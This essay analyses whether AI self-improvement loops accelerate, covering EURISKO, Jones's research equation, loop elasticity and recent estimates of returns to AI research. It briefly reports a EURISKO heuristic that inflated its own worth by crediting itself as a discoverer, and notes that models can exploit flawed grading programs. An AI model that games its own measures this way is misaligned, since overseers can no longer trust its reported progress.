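Yudkowsky's simplest example of a weak loop is an optimising compiler. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run, and an optimising compiler also makes those instructions run faster. If a programmer runs one on its own code, the new version does the same job faster. Running the new version on that code again produces an identical program, so the loop ends after one gain and k is zero.

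He then considered a more favourable case. Suppose there are so many possible speed-ups that the compiler runs out of time before it has tried them all. A faster compiler can try more of them in the same time, so the gains continue for a while:

- The first pass makes the compiler 20% faster than the original.
- The faster compiler gets 20% more done, so the second pass brings the total gain to 20% × 1.2 = 24%.
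- The third pass brings it to 20% × 1.24 = 24.8%.

The added gains are 20, 4 and 0.8 percentage points. Each is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2, and the total gain never exceeds 25%. For the gains to continue without limit, the first pass would have to at least double the compiler's speed, and there would always have to be more speed-ups to find.

The same reasoning works for any k below 1. If the direct gain is d, the next round adds k × d, the one after that k² × d, and so on. The total is

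d × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = d / (1 − k).

A k of 0.5 therefore doubles the direct gain, and a k of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. For the same reason, Fermi's count levelled off higher each time he drew out the rod. Drawing it out moved k closer to 1, so each chain ran longer before it died out.

A loop can therefore matter a great deal without exploding. Suppose a new technique makes an AI company's research 10% more productive and k is 0.9. The loop eventually raises that gain to 100%, so the company does twice as much research as before. Critics would be right that the loop is dying out, since each round produces less than the one before, but most of the company's progress would still come from the loop, as a researcher might say.

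The rule assumes that k is constant, which it rarely is, and it gives the final total without saying how long that takes. With k at 0.9, the first ten rounds deliver only about 6.5 of the eventual 10 units. The estimated total also becomes less reliable as k approaches 1. If k is measured as 0.9, give or take 0.05, the loop could multiply the direct gain by anything from about 7 to 20. If k is exactly 1, every round adds as much as the first and progress continues at a steady pace, while the rounds get bigger only if k is above 1.

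### Hidden labour and borrowed progress

Most people who overestimate k make one of two mistakes, and Yudkowsky found both in the idea of Engelbart as an UberTool.

The first mistake is to overlook hidden labour. Engelbart wrote enthusiastically, and correctly, that cutting and pasting text on a screen would be much easier than retyping it. But suppose he overestimated retyping's share of the work of writing by a factor of ten. He would then expect word processing to make a writer 20% more productive when the true figure was 2%. The rest of the work is coming up with good sentences and good arguments. People can't observe how they do this, so Engelbart couldn't improve it.

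Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky agreed that computers help enormously with some jobs, such as solving difficult integrals, but said that what mattered was "reinvestable improvement", the kind that goes into tools for making still better tools. As evidence, he mentioned that some people still preferred Emacs, a text editor from the 1970s. He also doubted that computer science would be very far behind if the mouse had never existed.

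Hanson had a point about the size of the effect, since most people would find it extremely hard to write modern software with 1950s equipment. But productivity at work in general can rise a lot while k stays small. Both men were guessing. Yudkowsky made up his 20% and 2% figures to illustrate the mistake, and he did not measure how much of a tool-builder's time goes into hidden labour.

The other mistake is to count progress that came from outside. Engelbart's team wrote its own software, but it depended on other people for chips, electricity and most of computer science. Suppose a laboratory makes 1% of the progress it uses and gets the other 99% from outside. If it raises its own productivity by 50%, its overall progress speeds up by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile in which only 1% of the uranium could take part in the chain reaction. He added that universities and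 companies routinely put up with obstacles that keep their scientists more than 10% below their potential, so a gain of 0.5% would easily go unnoticed.

The effects of the two mistakes multiply. If the expected 20% gain is really 2%, and the laboratory makes only 1% of its own progress, the gain it can reinvest is 0.02%.

Borrowed progress lowers k for the laboratory but not necessarily for the world. Once Engelbart's mouse had spread, it also helped the chip designers and programmers whose work he had relied on. Yudkowsky accepted that the mouse took over the world in this sense, through a slow, broad process that merged into ordinary economic growth. The value of k therefore depends on whose improvements are counted. A single company's k matters most for whether that company could pull ahead of everyone else, while the whole industry's k matters most for whether AI progress speeds up at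 all.

### EURISKO

A computer program that rewrites its own rules ought to avoid both problems, because it works out its own improvements without waiting for anyone outside. Douglas Lenat built such a program, EURISKO, at Stanford. His earlier program, AM, had explored mathematics with a large set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases. AM rediscovered many known concepts, but then its progress slowed, apparently because it could not find heuristics for the new fields it had opened up. In 1976 Lenat began work on EURISKO, which would look for heuristics as well as concepts.

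Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes a program that could change parts of itself. The program stored its heuristics in the same form as the rest of its knowledge, so a heuristic could work on the design of a spaceship, on another heuristic or on itself. EURISKO could also create new kinds of "slot", the labelled fields that held its knowledge, and it had access to the code that determined what it did next. Lenat hoped it would learn to improve that code, but its attempts always produced bugs, which he attributed partly to its limited knowledge of programming.

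EURISKO did sometimes improve its ability to improve itself. In one run it found that a heuristic had often been useful and tried to make it more general by changing an "and" in the heuristic's conditions to an "or". The new version registered as possibly relevant more often but didn't help more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. After testing these rules, it permanently kept one of them and a variant of another.

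EURISKO's most famous success was in Traveller, a war game with more than a hundred pages of rules, in which each player spends up to a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and supplied a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO then used 1,300 hours of computer time to simulate battles, work out why the winners had won and change the designs. It ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and carrying many small missiles. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet, helped by a heuristic from the first year that the best design is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme.

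EURISKO's win was a real achievement, but it took a lot of human work. About every twelve hours, Lenat went through the results, threw out the heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, and said neither could have won alone. He had also chosen the domain well. EURISKO mostly found loopholes in the rules. For example, a crew hit cut a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO gave ships that needed 99 people a crew of 101, and the first hit still left enough to run the ship.

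The program's results in mathematics were less impressive. Lenat gave it fifty heuristics for the field, and in about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts. It judged 200 of them interesting, and Lenat later agreed. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, roughly one for every five he had put in. This ratio doesn't measure k, because some heuristics are worth far more than others and the program could have run for longer. But a program on the verge of runaway self-improvement would probably have done better, and Lenat was sad to report that it found no powerful new heuristics specific to the branches of mathematics it explored.

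EURISKO could also appear to improve without improving. One heuristic quickly rose almost to the top of the program's scale of worth. Lenat eventually discovered that whenever the program made a promising conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. He had to put some of the code where the program could not change it. If a self-improving system has any influence over how its improvement is measured, its measured k can be high while its real k is close to zero.

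Lenat's 1983 paper is optimistic and does not describe a stalled program. According to *Lenat's creativity* (1993), he later concluded that AM and EURISKO ultimately failed as creative discovery systems, despite their impressive results. Much of what is known about EURISKO comes from Lenat himself, although its source code has since turned up, as *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes.

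### Why it stalled

Yudkowsky thought that EURISKO was more recursive than either people or natural selection, because it could change even the rules by which it changed its rules. But he thought it lacked "insight", the kind of abstract understanding that solves a whole class of problems at once. Its changes were either blind or made by simple procedures, so it improved itself a little and then stalled.

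Lenat first blamed the way the program represented its knowledge. AM had worked because useful mathematical ideas are very short when written in LISP, the programming language he used. A small change to a two-line definition often produces another meaningful definition. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, the definitions grew to half a page, and small changes mostly broke them. Small changes were even more likely to break heuristics, many of which were over a page long from the start. Lenat and Brown admitted in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that learning new heuristics was much harder than anyone first realised.

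Lenat's remedy was to split each heuristic into many small slots. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce useful results again. But the program then needed a new kind of slot for about every seven heuristics it found. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, took the main lesson of EURISKO to be that a discovery program needs a close match between the form of its expressions and their meaning. In terms of k, each success made the program's knowledge bulkier and the next success harder, unless the program also kept redesigning its own language, which it rarely did.

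By the time he wrote *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat believed the biggest bottleneck was common sense. He thought a program without the everyday knowledge people share could not learn much more by itself, so he began Cyc, a project to enter that knowledge by hand. An encyclopedia entry by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox gives a more practical version of the same reason, which is that EURISKO needed many new concepts and starting heuristics for every field it was applied to.

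Hanson took Lenat's side. He argued that anyone who called EURISKO the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from building it. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. In his view, it contained English words in a tidy structure but almost no real knowledge, because it lacked the machinery that gives words their meaning.

The language models of the 2020s partly support both positions. They have the broad general knowledge that Lenat thought a learning program needed, and it has made them far more useful. But they got it from training on huge amounts of text rather than from people typing in facts, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. They can also usually change a long program without breaking it, which EURISKO could never do with its control code. The obstacles that stopped EURISKO are therefore much smaller now. This makes EURISKO weak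 evidence that a modern loop would stall, but smaller obstacles don't by themselves raise k above 1.

### The Intel test and Hanson's replies

Yudkowsky also suggested testing how strong a loop is by changing only what it produces and seeing whether its progress speeds up or slows down.

Yudkowsky applied this to Intel, the chip maker, because people had told him that computer progress was already recursive. He assumed that chips at the time doubled in power every eighteen months. He then imagined Intel's engineers working on ten-year-old computers from 1998, or on computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the extra speed but not copy the design. He guessed that neither change would matter much, and that the doubling time would become about nineteen months with the older computers or seventeen with the newer ones. He acknowledged that he didn't work at Intel and might be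 wrong.

For contrast, he imagined engineers who were software running on the chips they designed. If they received chips six doublings ahead of their own, they would think 64 times as fast, and chip progress would speed up by the same factor in calendar time. He didn't consider this realistic, but it is an example of a strong loop.

This test can mislead because taking a tool away can do much more harm than improving it does good. Intel couldn't design modern chips without design software, since nobody could lay out billions of transistors by hand, but software that ran twice as fast might save it only a few weeks. Similarly, a company that says it could no longer manage without AI has shown that it needs AI, but not that better AI would speed up its work.

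Hanson objected that "recursive" could mean two things. If it means that growth accelerates, nobody can assume that AI research is recursive, because that is the claim in dispute. If it means only that two things help each other, Engelbart's tools were recursive too, and the claim that growth will accelerate still needs an argument. He also asked where Yudkowsky drew the line between a "tremendous" effect and a small one.

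Yudkowsky answered that recursion is a difference between two versions of a system, one in which the output feeds back strongly and one in which it does not, rather than something a system simply has or lacks. Hanson replied that he could see how to define this difference in a very simple model but not in a realistic one. His complaint was fair. The number k gives "insufficiently recursive" a scale, but neither of them measured k for a real research project.

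In 2010 Hanson added an argument about cities. New York is very valuable because of how it is organised, but no one has a deep theory of cities that would let them design a far better one from scratch. Cities improve as people get thousands of details right, and each change has to fit everything around it. Hanson thought minds were the same, and that no one would ever know enough to redesign one all at once.

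If he was right, an AI that improves AI will have to find many small gains, each of which needs adjustments elsewhere. This is stronger evidence against sudden leaps of insight than against a high k. Machines may be very good at trying thousands of small changes, if testing each one takes few resources.

### Applying the test to a coding assistant

A coding assistant in 2026 falls somewhere between Engelbart's mouse and the mind Yudkowsky envisioned. It speeds up the work of people who decide what to build, as the mouse did, but it also does some of the thinking. To estimate its k, we have to track how much the time it saves contributes to a better assistant.

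The most direct way for one improvement to lead to another is through training material. A model can write practice problems for its successor, along with programs to grade the answers, and the successor may then write better ones. This method has the weakness that Lenat discovered. If a grading program has a flaw, the model being trained can learn to exploit it, and its scores then rise faster than its skill.

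An assistant that speeds up training code also helps its successor. As with the self-optimising compiler, each piece of code can get only so much faster. But the compiler only did the same job faster, whereas an AI company can use the computing power it saves to train a more capable model or run more experiments.

When the assistant repairs a crashed experiment or finds a bug, researchers can try more ideas, as long as they have the chips to run them. Work on customer products helps develop the next assistant only indirectly, for instance by earning money for more chips.

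Hidden labour is most likely to be a problem in choosing experiments and interpreting strange results. If these decisions largely determine how good the next model is, an assistant could write ten times as much code and shorten the wait for its successor only slightly. The extra code would help much more if progress depends mostly on testing large numbers of fairly obvious ideas. People who disagree about k for coding assistants often disagree about which of these is true.

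Suppose an AI company reports that its engineers produce twice as much code with an AI assistant. The overall improvement could be much smaller than that figure suggests.

1. Some of the extra code is not worth having, so useful coding rises by 50% instead of 100%.
2. Coding accounts for about 40% of the work that makes the next assistant better, so that work gets roughly 20% more productive.
3. The company makes only half of the progress it relies on and gets the rest from suppliers, published research and competitors, so the overall gain is about 10%.

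The reported gain was 100%, but only 10% is available for the next round. Other assumptions would give other results, and the third step reduces the gain less for AI companies than it did for Engelbart. They sell their assistants to chip designers and to one another, so the progress they borrow speeds up as well. To get k, we would still need to know how much the extra 10% of research improves the next assistant. The improvement might be more than 10%, or much less if good ideas are getting harder to find.

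A company could learn more by running a version of the Intel test. It could give some research teams last year's assistant and others the newest one, then compare how long each group takes to produce an improvement that makes it into the next model. Counting lines of code would not be enough, because it measures only the first step. The comparison would also need to run long enough for teams to change how they work, since Engelbart was probably right that people take time to develop new skills with a new tool.

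Any result would go out of date. AI assistants keep taking on more of the research, whereas the mouse never took over more of Engelbart's job. k tends to rise as the assistants take over tasks and leave less hidden labour for people, but it tends to fall as they use up the easy improvements. A k of 0.3 this year could therefore be much higher or much lower two years later.

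## Calculating whether the feedback loop speeds up or slows down

The multiplication factor k doesn't include how long each round of improvement takes, so we need a formula for the rate of AI progress to work out whether it speeds up. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) wanted such a formula to replace arguments from historical analogy. He asked what returns an AI would get on "cognitive reinvestment", which means using its thinking to get more computing power or better algorithms so that it can think more. He described three possible outcomes.

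In an "intelligence fizzle", each step up in performance takes exponentially more work. For example, 1,000 units of work might produce 3 units of improvement, and a million units only 6. An AI that reinvested its first 3 units would have 1,003 units of work, which would raise its improvement from 3 to about 3.001. In an "intelligence combustion", returns stay close to what the world economy has had for decades, and AI gradually raises the rate of growth. Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year fits this scenario. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI gets much higher returns than people ever have, because it can reinvest in faster processing and better basic algorithms.

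Yudkowsky thought an explosion more likely, partly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not require exponentially more natural selection. He called this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. Even if it is right, it concerns only how quickly improvements get harder to find, because natural selection doesn't become a better designer when brains improve. No one knows whether AI engineering gets harder at the same pace as evolution did. Yudkowsky left the shape of the returns as an open problem, and later researchers mostly used an equation from economics to work on it.

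### Jones's model of research

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research raises the level of technology. For AI, the level A can stand for algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, a company needs half as much computing power to reach the same ability. With L for the amount of research labour, the equation is

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here ^ means "to the power of", and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

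The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress increases with extra labour. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress. They usually make less than that, because some try the same idea or get in one another's way, which economists call stepping on toes. With a λ of 0.7, twice as many researchers make about 1.6 times as much progress.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed staff would raise A by the same percentage every year. When β is positive, that percentage falls as A rises, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. With a β of 0.5 and a fixed staff, each doubling of A takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

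A company in this position can keep a steady pace only by hiring. With a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5, it needs about 5% more researchers for every 7% rise in A. Jones thought the world economy had managed this because better technology supported a larger population, which included more researchers.

### Letting AI supply the labour

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, as well as people would, on a fixed stock of chips. When their algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research labour is then L = C × A, where C is computing power. As Ord shows, putting this into Jones's equation gives

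rate of progress = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The new exponent on A, 1+λ−β, is the loop elasticity. If it is 1.2, a 1% rise in efficiency makes progress 1.2% faster, so efficiency's percentage growth rate keeps rising even without new chips or people. If the elasticity is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time.

The elasticity exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. This means the AI labour that each gain makes available must speed up progress more than the growing difficulty slows it. Good's argument needed a premise of this kind, and researchers can try to measure it in this form.

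Many papers state the same condition as a ratio, λ/β > 1, but their notation differs. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses r for the ratio, while Ord uses r for the exponent. With a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5, r is 1.4 under the first definition and 1.2 under the second. The ratio alone doesn't determine how fast the loop accelerates. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.8 and a λ of 0.4 with a β of 0.32 both give a ratio of 1.25, but the loop elasticity is 1.2 in the first case and 1.08 in the second.

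The step L = C × A assumes that AI does every part of the research and that the cost of running a model falls as fast as the cost of training one. It also adds more AI researchers without making any of them smarter, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence. But the equation also overstates progress in one way, because it counts only research labour, and real researchers also have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

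### Two worked cases

Suppose that efficiency doubles in the first six months after AI takes over the research.

With a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5, the loop elasticity is 1.2. Each doubling of A raises the percentage growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes only 0.87 times as long. The first doubling takes 6 months, the second 5.2, the third 4.5, the fourth 4.0, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore take a finite time, 6 / (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months, at which point A becomes infinite in the model.

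If β is 0.9 instead, the loop elasticity is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last. The doublings take 6, 6.9, 7.9, 9.1 months and so on.

| Loop elasticity | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,000-fold gain | Time to a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 23 months | 35 months | 43 months |
| 1.0 | equally long | 30 months | 60 months | 120 months |
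| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 40 months | 121 months | 605 months |

The cases look alike at first. The second doubling ends after about 11 months with an elasticity of 1.2 and after about 13 months with 0.8, so an observer with a year of slightly noisy data could easily mistake one for the other. But a million-fold gain takes under four years with an elasticity of 1.2 and fifty years with 0.8.

In Jones's equation, efficiency can grow without a ceiling even when the loop elasticity is below 1. With an elasticity of 0.8, it grows roughly as the fifth power of time. When k is below 1, however, the total gain has a ceiling, because k measures only what each improvement sets off in the next round. In Jones's equation the AI researchers keep working whether or not their last idea led to another, so even an elasticity of 0 would give the same amount of progress every month.

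The loop can still be important when the elasticity is below 1. Suppose β is 0.9 and a fixed human staff does the research. The exponent on A is only 0.1, and a thousandfold gain takes almost 300 years. When AI supplies the labour, the same gain takes ten years. Most people would call the second case a revolution, even though progress slows down in percentage terms in both.

Ord notes that modellers typically expect the equation to stop fitting before the divergence at 46 months, though it could hold for many doublings first. So this divergence, like the one in Solomonoff's example, is not a forecast. It also depends on the exact form of the equation. If the rate of progress were proportional to A × log(A), growth would eventually outpace any exponential but never reach infinity in finite time. Ord thinks this form is plausible if each AI researcher gets slightly more productive as the total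 number rises, for instance because they share ideas. Growth also can't reach infinity in finite time if each cycle of the loop takes at least some minimum time.

### Estimates from past software research

Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate λ and β from the history of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program with years of frequent updates. They compared its gains in efficiency between 2013 and 2024 with the number of tests its developers completed each day. Progress was mostly gradual, apart from a jump in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The best fit gave a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, a ratio of about 0.83. If AI had supplied the labour with the same λ and β, the loop elasticity would have been about 0.92, just below the threshold. But the standard error on the ratio was 0.15, so the true ratio could be above 1.

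For each of four other fields, they had only one average rate of progress. They measured labour by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. They then started with a very wide range of possible values and narrowed it using that single observation.

| Field | Central estimate of λ/β | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
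| SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method for problems such as allocating limited resources) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Every central estimate is above 1, which is some evidence that software research can pass the threshold. The evidence is weak because three of the four ranges include values below 1, and the fourth, for SAT solvers, relies on a very rough figure for progress. Erdil and colleagues took that figure from a statement in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, and assumed that hardware had doubled every two years.

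The estimates of λ are also suspicious. In all four fields the central value is above 1, which would mean that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress. Jones expected λ to be below 1. The ranges are wide enough to include more ordinary values, but some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from something else that grew along with their numbers, such as computing power. Erdil and colleagues warn that counting people can miss the computers they use for experiments. If computing power did account for some of the progress, the return to labour alone is lower than the table suggests.

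Better data would not necessarily solve this. Erdil and colleagues had 66 annual observations for the productivity of the whole US economy, but researcher numbers and productivity had risen so closely together that the data were only about as useful as three observations for telling λ and β apart. They estimated a ratio of roughly 0.25, far below their figures for software, but could not show at the usual statistical standard that the number of researchers had affected productivity at all.

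Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also examined returns to software research in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. According to Cunningham and colleagues, neither that report nor Erdil's study found that software progress would speed up if research effort stayed fixed. Acceleration therefore depends on AI adding research labour.

Modellers have to choose a number anyway. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses a ratio of 1.25 based on Erdil and colleagues' results. Its default β is 0.4 / 1.25, or 0.32, with about an order of magnitude of uncertainty. If λ stays at 0.4, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers the loop elasticity from 1.3 to 0.4. A model that produces an explosion with the default β may well not produce one with another reasonable value.

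In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill concluded in 2025 that the evidence hints at increasing returns but rests on weak data and badly specified models, and they called for targeted experiments. One reader replied that researchers would learn more by studying what stops AI from doing the actual work, such as its difficulty in learning continuously or applying what it knows to new situations. The two suggestions are compatible, since studying these obstacles would help predict when AI can supply the labour, and experiments on research inputs would help predict what happens after that.

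### Adding up several loops

Better algorithms help produce still better ones in several ways. Cunningham and colleagues draw these as a network in which each link has its own elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to find its strength, then add up the strengths of all the loops.

The basic model has two feedback loops. In the shorter loop, the current level of efficiency makes new improvements easier or harder to find. This loop has an elasticity of 1−β in Jones's equation. In the longer loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up research. If a 1% gain in efficiency gives 1% more AI labour, and 1% more labour gives λ% more progress, this loop has an elasticity of 1 × λ. The two elasticities again add up to 1+λ−β. The network lets researchers measure each link separately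 and add others later.

To put numbers into the model, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition as a product of three quantities:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

A product of 1 corresponds to a loop elasticity of 1. Capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI tests into one scale.

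They set the return to research, λ/β, to 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and experimental computing power that companies put into it. They set the capability gained from efficiency to 6.5 ECI points for each increase by a factor of about 2.7, or 4.5 points per doubling. Models have gained this much from increases in training compute, and they assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling computing power.

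They have almost no evidence on the remaining quantity, so they work out how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. The threshold is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research productivity for each ECI point. Gaining one point takes about 15% more efficiency, and that makes further improvements harder to find. With a return to research of 1, research effort also has to rise by 15% to stop the growth rate from falling, and the more capable AI has to supply at least that increase. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

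They estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). To meet the threshold over all 16 points, productivity would have had to rise about tenfold.

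Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was probably not yet accelerating by itself, though the loop seemed to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People were estimating their own productivity, and human labour is only one input to research. The survey also concerned Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for a different model. Correcting the survey for optimism would lower the 9% and strengthen the conclusion.

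Other errors could reverse this result. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have raised productivity much more than the early ones. If the first eight points raised it by only 10% in total and the last eight accounted for the rest, each of the last eight raised it by more than 17% on average, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate by Ho in which efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a 9% gain would exceed it. But inputs may also have grown faster, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

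Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of inputs. Erdil and colleagues tried this shortcut on Stockfish and got 2.4, about three times their more careful estimate. The shortcut is reliable only when both efficiency and inputs have grown steadily for long enough. If it overstated the return for AI by the same factor, the threshold would be about 46% per point. The threshold could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 46%, so the calculation is more useful for deciding what companies should measure than for ruling out acceleration today.

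Even an accurate figure might not hold for long. Suppose that training a model involves two procedures, each of which uses half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that procedure ten times as efficient would reduce the total computing power needed by 45%, and no further improvement to it could bring the reduction above 50%. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall unless AI learned to improve the other procedure too. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt and think AI is likely to go through such spurts.

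Loops that run through money strengthen the feedback instead, because more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. On the figures above, the software loop has a strength of just under 0.6, so the money loops would have to add about 0.4 for the total to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues leave these loops out of their calculation, partly because they expect them to be slower.

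### The recursive reproduction number

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a "recursive reproduction number" for AI research, similar to the number of people each patient infects in an outbreak. It is the boost that a gain in capability gives to later research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effect of a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

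In the simplest case the boost is λ and the growing difficulty is β, so the reproduction number equals the ratio λ/β. As with the loop elasticity, progress continues even when the value is below 1. A lucky breakthrough then puts a company ahead of its expected path, but the advantage shrinks over time.

Burtsev adds a term for how much of the potential boost gets through the company's procedures. AI may produce a good idea that nobody has time to test, or code that fails a security review. Suppose λ is 0.7 but only 60% of the benefit gets through. The effective boost is then 0.42, and with a β of 0.5 the reproduction number falls from 1.4 to 0.84. A company could therefore cross the threshold by getting better at checking and using its AI's work, even if the AI stayed the same, so the loop doesn't take off at any particular level of intelligence.

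In Burtsev's basic model, extra chips and researchers make progress faster without changing the reproduction number, because they speed up both the gains and the rise in difficulty. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that the loop is amplifying itself. Amodei's claim of much faster progress could be true with a reproduction number above or below 1. A company whose number had just passed 1 might notice nothing unusual for some time.

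Burtsev also shows how a period of amplification can end. In his example, difficulty rises as researchers approach the limit of their current approach, from 2 at the start to 4 halfway to the limit and 10 at four-fifths of the way. If the boost stays at 5, the reproduction number falls from 2.5 to 1.25 and then to 0.5. The amplification ends well before progress reaches the limit, unless someone discovers a new approach with more room for improvement.

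The calculation can give different results for a company and for the industry. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published research and products. Neither could sustain the loop alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Yudkowsky treated borrowed progress mainly as a reason one laboratory's loop would be weak, but in this example it makes the combined loop strong enough to sustain itself.

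### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that leading defenders of the hypothesis assume, without enough support, the rapid growth an intelligence explosion needs. They claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Diminishing returns are one of Thorstad's five reasons for doubting this.

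One argument he criticizes comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described the rate at which intelligence grows as the effort put into improving a system divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Bostrom suggested that progress in hardware and software had doubled the intelligence of systems every 18 months, and inferred that recalcitrance falls as systems become more intelligent, halving each time intelligence doubles. Once a system supplies its own effort, doubling its intelligence makes progress four times as fast, which is a loop elasticity of 2. If the first doubling took six months, the next would take three, and the predicted intelligence would become infinite within a year.

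Thorstad replies in the online *Summary* of his paper that this confuses computing power with intelligence. Over fifty years, exponential growth in hardware has brought much slower growth in what computers can do, so recalcitrance has apparently been rising. Bostrom's inference from steady doubling to falling recalcitrance also requires research effort to have stayed the same, but it grew enormously over that period. Jones's equation predicts steady progress when the workforce is growing and ideas are getting harder to find.

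Thorstad makes the stronger case in this exchange, but his point about hardware depends on the scale used to measure progress. Doubling Stockfish's speed adds about 100 points to its chess rating, according to the conversion that Erdil and colleagues use. Ten doublings make it about a thousand times as fast and add about 1,000 points. The same program can therefore show sharply diminishing returns to hardware when measured by rating and steady exponential progress when measured by efficiency.

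For the feedback loop, the relevant measure of improvement is how much research the system can do. In the version of Jones's model with AI labour, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, even if none of them is any smarter. Thorstad's point about hardware is therefore less of a problem for a labour explosion than for Bostrom's argument. It would still apply if large numbers of AI researchers added little, as in Yudkowsky's fizzle, where millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only slightly more than one. In that case, λ in the equation would be very low.

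Diminishing returns also don't rule out acceleration. In the first worked case, β was 0.5, so ideas got harder to find at a considerable rate, but progress still accelerated because AI labour grew fast enough to compensate. Thorstad thinks diminishing returns are an objection that people who predict an explosion have to answer, and that their arguments so far don't answer it, but he does not claim that the objection settles the matter.

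*Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to philosophical critics of the singularity hypothesis, offers two defences. The first is to retreat to a weaker version of the hypothesis, which is easier to support and still nearly as worrying for AI safety. This is reasonable given the worked cases, since a loop could produce a thousandfold gain in ten years without ever passing the threshold. The second is that evidence from machine learning makes strong growth plausible. The central estimate of 1.44 for computer vision fits that claim, but the range goes down to 0.82, so the evidence falls well short of the support Thorstad asks for. It gives just as little support for confidence that the loop will slow down.

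## Finding what the loop has to wait for: computing power, people and time

Suppose AI makes 80% of the work in AI research ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. Work that used to take 100 days now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so research could never go more than five times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

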